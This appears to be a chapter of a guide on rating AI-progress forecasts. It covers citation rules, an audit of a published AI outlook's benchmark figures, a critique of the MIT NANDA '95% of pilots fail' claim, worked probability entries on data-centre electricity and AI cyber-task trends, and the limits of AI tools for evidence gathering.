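A finished entry includes the source of each figure, what the figure measured, and what would change the probability, so that someone else can repeat the rating. The citations take most of the work because people who quote a figure often give it a different meaning from the people who measured it.

### Rules for citing a trend

1. Cite the body that measured the figure, not a newspaper or report that relayed it.
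2. Give the date of the measurement, the version of the test and the conditions.
3. State who paid for the measurement and who gains if readers believe it.
4. Count sources that share data as one source.
5. Include the strongest evidence against the rating.
6. Set a date for the next review.

"AI doubles every seven months, according to METR" is a poor citation because METR has published several doubling times. A better version is "In January 2026 METR estimated, on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, that the 50% task horizon of leading models released since 2023 had doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161)." The forecaster should add that METR corrected its fitting method in March, so the true doubling time is probably a little longer.

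Interested parties often have the only data, so under the third rule an entry can cite them if it discloses their interest. An admission against a source's interest deserves extra weight. For example, OpenAI published the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark in 2024 and announced its defects itself in February 2026. A sceptic could reply that the announcement served OpenAI's interest, because a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, was at or near the top of the ranking by then. The entry should include both OpenAI's announcement and the rival's ranking.

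How soon to review an entry depends on how fast its figures go out of date. If a quantity doubles every four months, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of eight, so the entry needs a review every few months. If the quantity grows by 15% a year, the entry can wait for the next annual estimate.

### Auditing a published outlook

The appliedAI Institute's outlook assigns a 5% probability to a plateau in AI progress and 45% to acceleration. It is one of the few outlooks that outsiders can audit, because the team publishes a current reading, a confidence label and numbered sources for each signal. The team dates its last expert review to 6 August 2026. Readers can easily compare four of the outlook's figures with the original published measurements.

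The outlook gives 79.2% as the top score on SWE-bench Verified and labels the evidence "High" confidence. OpenAI had advised developers to switch to another benchmark more than five months before the August review, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The appliedAI team still describes every problem as solvable by design and attributes the missing 21 points to the hardest problems, although OpenAI had traced part of the gap to faulty tests.

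The team also miscalculated the trend. It describes the rise from about 33% in mid-2024 to nearly 80% in early 2026 as a doubling every six to eight months, but the score doubled only 1.3 times in about 19 months, or once every 15 months. A doubling every seven months would have taken the score past 100% by mid-2025. OpenAI reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its announcement. The team's forecast of 90% by late 2026 or early 2027 was still a reasonable extrapolation, since the score would reach 90% around March 2027 if the odds of a correct answer kept growing at the rate OpenAI reported. But with so many faulty tests, a model might reach 90% only by remembering answers, and a score above 90% is part of one of the institute's triggers for reconsidering its probabilities.

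The outlook lists the same score, with the same four sources, under two of its four drivers, agent autonomy and automated research, so one benchmark counts twice. It also lists 76.8% on the benchmark's "Bash" ranking. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that those results come from one standard agent rather than from the laboratories' own reports, which makes them better for comparing models.

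The outlook lists scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 75.7% for the "previous best", OpenAI's o3. The source it cites, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives the 75.7% for ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set. The result dates from December 2024, before ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. OpenAI later confirmed that the model tested was a preview, different from the o3 it released.

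The appliedAI team infers gains of 5 to 10 points a quarter and expects AI to match people on the benchmark within 12 to 18 months. The rise from 75.7% to 84.6% can't support that, because the scores come from different tests. Comparing them probably makes progress look slower than it was. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the newer test requires deeper abstraction, so o3 would very likely have scored lower on it.

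The outlook's seven-month doubling time matches the headline figure in METR's original paper, but METR had published newer, faster estimates by the time of the review. The team uses the old rate to forecast two-week tasks by 2029. This matches a calculation starting from the 60-minute horizon of February 2025, since reaching 80 working hours takes 6.3 doublings, or 44 months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, even the seven-month rate leads to two-week tasks in September 2027. The team also presents the figure as evidence of how long agents work on their own inside companies, but METR measures how long its test tasks take people.

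One entry gives two totals for 2026 spending by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, "$600B+" and "$350B+", and cites the same Axios article for both. By the Financial Times' count, the four companies spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. The lower total would therefore have meant a cut from 2025, and the outlook's figure for 2025, just over $250 billion, is also far too low. The $600 billion figure was only out of date. The team uses that figure to argue against a plateau, so the contradiction doesn't damage that argument.

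The outlook also cites a 2023 paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond for a 6–20% fall in entry-level employment, but that paper studied the productivity of customer-support agents. The outlook is still labelled version 1.0, dated March 2026, although the institute's rules call for a new number with each quarterly update. Readers therefore can't tell what changed in August.

Correcting the ARC, METR and spending figures would strengthen the case for fast progress. On SWE-bench, faulty tests understate ability and leaked answers overstate it. The audit therefore gives no reason to raise the 5% probability of a plateau. But it casts doubt on the confidence labels, since three of the four figures appear in entries marked "High". A reviewer would have caught most of the errors in an afternoon by opening the cited pages.

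### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Sometimes readers can't easily open the cited source. Estrada (2025) reported in *MIT report*, a Fortune article published on 18 August, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says the study behind the article was then available only through a request form, and that the figure contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq index.

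The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a project from the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The team asked organisations about custom-built or bought AI systems for specific business tasks. Of all the organisations, 60% had evaluated such a system, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore about 25%. This rate excludes the 80% that never ran one.

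Journalists and the NANDA team both got this wrong. The team calls 95% "the failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", and its summary claims that 95% of organisations get no return at all. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) repeated the claim about organisations. Between them, they used the same number for failed pilots, failed products and organisations without a return.

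The study also counted a tool as a success only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one that broke even counted as a failure. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor quoted in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025), points out that failure in this sense doesn't mean zero return. The 5% figure also leaves out personal AI tools, which employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used for work.

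Estrada reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the study itself, and thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three out of 52, the 95% interval is about 1% to 16%. If about ten of the 52 had run a pilot, three successes give an interval of 7% to 65%, which is too wide to show whether most pilots fail. The NANDA team calls its figures "directionally accurate".

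The team concluded that companies need AI systems that remember and learn, and recommended the kind of agents its members develop. The team's critics have interests too. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, sells research on companies' AI projects, and he admits that its database is skewed towards successes. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on the risks of powerful AI, which would be less urgent if AI were mostly hype.

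Surveys of the same broad subject give very different success rates. Fortune (2025) reports results from the consultancy Capgemini and from S&P Global, and Romero (2025) contrasts NANDA's figure with one from Wharton in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*. The consultancy McKinsey asked about operating profit in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

| Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
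| 5% | Organisations with a successful task-specific AI tool, out of all those asked | MIT NANDA, 2025 |
| 12% | AI pilots that reached production | Capgemini, 2023, in Fortune |
| 25% | Organisations with a successful task-specific tool, out of those that ran a pilot | Wiblin's calculation from MIT NANDA |
| 37% | Respondents who say AI has contributed to operating profit | McKinsey, 2026 |
| 58% | Generative AI pilots not abandoned | S&P Global, 2025, in Fortune |
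| 75% | Enterprises that report a positive return | Wharton, 2025, in Romero |

McKinsey's figure is better for forecasting a trend, because McKinsey asked about profit in two consecutive years and found almost no change. NANDA's 5% is a signal at best. A fair citation would be: "In a 2025 study based on 52 interviews, about 5% of organisations had a task-specific AI tool with a marked and sustained effect, and about 20% had piloted one. The study's authors develop AI agents."

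### A slow entry: electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments fund, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity used. Their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017. The IEA projected 945 TWh for 2030, which implies growth of about 15% a year.

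The report version and what its figure counts also matter. An earlier IEA report, *Electricity 2024*, gave about 460 TWh for 2022, but that included cryptocurrency mining. Plotting the two figures as one series would make consumption appear to fall.

The example claim is that the IEA will have published an estimate of at least 600 TWh for a completed year. The IEA can estimate a full year only after it ends, so its latest estimate will probably cover 2026 by the end of 2027, and 2027 by the end of 2028. Consumption was 415 TWh in 2024, so it would have to grow 20% a year to reach 600 TWh in 2026, or 13% a year to reach it in 2027. The 20% rate is faster than both the past rate and the IEA's projection, and the 13% rate is between them.

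Suppose an analyst expects average growth of 15% a year and judges the typical error to be 5 percentage points. The chance of at least 20% is then about 15%, and the chance of at least 13% is about 65%. The IEA might also revise its figure for 2024, which adds uncertainty and moves both probabilities towards 50%, to roughly 20% and 60%.

Growth in data centres' total electricity use can speed up even if AI and non-AI use each grow at a constant rate. Suppose AI accounts for a fifth of the total and its use grows by 40% a year, while the rest grows by 8%. The total then grows by 14% in the first year, 16% in the second and 17% in the third, because AI's share keeps rising. At these invented rates, it would reach 550 TWh in 2026 and 646 TWh in 2027.

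| Part | Entry, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The IEA will have published an estimate of at least 600 TWh for data centres worldwide in a completed calendar year, excluding cryptocurrency mining |
| Probability | 20% by 31 December 2027; 60% by 31 December 2028 |
| Impact | Harm: level 3 for consumers in a country the size of the UK, if demand raises electricity prices there by £3 per megawatt-hour. Benefit: not rated, because electricity use doesn't measure what AI's users gain |
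| Confidence | Medium. The series is long and changes slowly, but the IEA relies on modelling more than meter readings, and the starting figure is for 2024 |
| Evidence | IEA, *Energy and AI*, April 2025. Reports that repeat its figures don't count as further sources |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that computing in data centres rose more than sixfold from 2010 to 2018 while electricity use rose by about 6% |
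| What would change it | A revised IEA baseline; large data centres waiting for grid connections; a sharp cut in technology companies' spending plans |
| Next review | At the IEA's next estimate, and no later than June 2027 |

The price effect is invented. In a country that uses 300 TWh a year, a rise of £3 per megawatt-hour adds £900 million a year to bills, just inside level 3 on the illustrative scale. The 60% is the probability that the world total reaches 600 TWh. A national ministry would need a separate probability for the price rise in its own country. Anyone who reuses the entry should first replace the 2024 baseline with the IEA's latest estimate.

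### A fast entry: AI and cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert needs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute reported that the newest models were above its earlier trend.

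The doubling time matters to anyone whose defences take years to put in place. Over a two-year security programme, the tasks become 8 times as long at eight months per doubling, 16 times as long at six months and 64 times as long at four. A plan based on the December figure could be badly out of date before the work is finished.

| Part | Entry, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The Institute's latest estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks is six months or less. The claim is void if the Institute has published no estimate in the previous 12 months |
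| Probability | 80% on 31 December 2027; 65% on 31 December 2028 |
| Impact | Harm: level 3 for a country the size of the UK, equivalent to one "moderate" cyberattack a year on the national register. Benefit: also level 3, if defenders use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses first |
| Confidence | Medium for 2027, low for 2028. One body does the measuring, with a limited set of tasks |
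| Evidence | The Institute's reports of December 2025 and May 2026; METR's software tasks as partly overlapping support |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Test environments usually lack alert defenders, and nobody has timed people on many of the longest tasks |
| What would change it | A new estimate from the Institute; two successive leading models below the trend; a change in the tasks or in how the Institute counts success |
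| Next review | March 2027, or within two weeks of a new estimate |

The probability can be lower for the later date because a doubling time can get longer again, so this claim can be true in 2027 and false in 2028. The electricity claim stays true once the IEA has published an estimate of 600 TWh.

### Updating after new evidence

Suppose an analyst had rated the cyber claim in December 2025, when the Institute's estimate was still eight months. METR's software tasks already suggested a faster pace, so a reasonable probability for the end of 2027 might have been 40%. The odds are then 40 to 60, or 0.67.

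In May 2026 the Institute reported that the newest models were above its trend. The analyst now needs two judgements. If the claim is going to prove true, such a report was fairly likely, say 75%. If it is going to prove false, the report was less likely, say 15%. The evidence is therefore five times as likely in the first case as in the second, and the analyst multiplies the odds by five:

0.67 × 5 = 3.3, or a probability of 77%

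The same publication gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at 80% success. The two organisations test many of the same models, so the Institute's figure already reflects most of this evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80%. If the evidence were independent, it might justify multiplying by another factor of three instead, which would give 91%.

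| Date of rating | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40% | 35% | First rating, based on a doubling time of eight months |
| May 2026 | 80% | 65% | New models above the trend; METR's figure given little weight because the models overlap |

The rise is smaller for 2028 because the estimate for that year depends largely on models that don't exist yet. The entry should keep the old row. Without it, a reader in 2028 could not score the first rating, and the analyst might misremember having always said 80%. The log should also record reviews that changed nothing, so that readers know somebody checked.

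### How far to trust AI tools with the evidence

Keeping dozens of entries up to date is tedious, and many people who do foresight work already use AI for part of it. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* reports a mid-2025 survey by the Forum and the OECD of 167 experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI, mostly to scan for signals and summarise material. The most common benefit was saving time, named by 39%, while only 7% named better quality or scope. Their main worry was whether they could trust the output. They also worried that AI relies heavily on English-language and Western sources, which could hide early signals from elsewhere.

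The appliedAI Institute uses AI to monitor signals, find news and draft its current readings, and human experts review the results. It warns readers that some developments may be missing or misinterpreted. Outsiders can't tell whether a person or an AI tool put o3's score under the wrong benchmark, but the reviewers missed it. The mistake is easy to miss because the number is genuine, the source exists and the two tests' names differ by one digit.

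Small error rates add up over a whole entry. If an AI assistant gets 5% of figures wrong and an entry has 20 figures, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^20, or 36%. Spot checks are weak protection, because finding no errors in ten randomly chosen citations from a long list is compatible with an error rate of about 25%. An analyst should therefore open the original page for every figure that affects the probability, and can spot-check the rest.

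AI tools are least reliable for hindcasts, in which they should use only what people knew at the chosen date, because an apparent prediction may draw on later information. Paleka and colleagues found that such information is hard to exclude. When they searched Google for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020, they still got pages about American politics, an association that dates from the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023, described a presidential meeting of November 2023 once they told it that its cutoff was later. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, because the press had already discussed a possible visit.

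A question can also reveal its own answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine testing a forecaster in 2025 on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question is already settled can deduce that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set, and at least 10% in another, gave the answer away in a similar way. The reliable test is to have the tool forecast questions that are still open and wait for the outcomes.

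An AI model's probability also shouldn't count as an extra vote on a panel. Many questions about AI have been on public forecasting sites for years, and those forecasts may be in the model's training data or search results. If the model repeats them, adding its answer to the panel counts the same opinions twice.

AI tools are more useful for tasks whose results a person can check quickly. They can watch for the next IEA estimate, search in languages the analyst doesn't read, look for evidence against a rating, and redo the arithmetic. The analyst should ask the tool for the exact sentence and page where each figure appears, then check both against the original source. A person should still decide which sources share data and what probability to publish.
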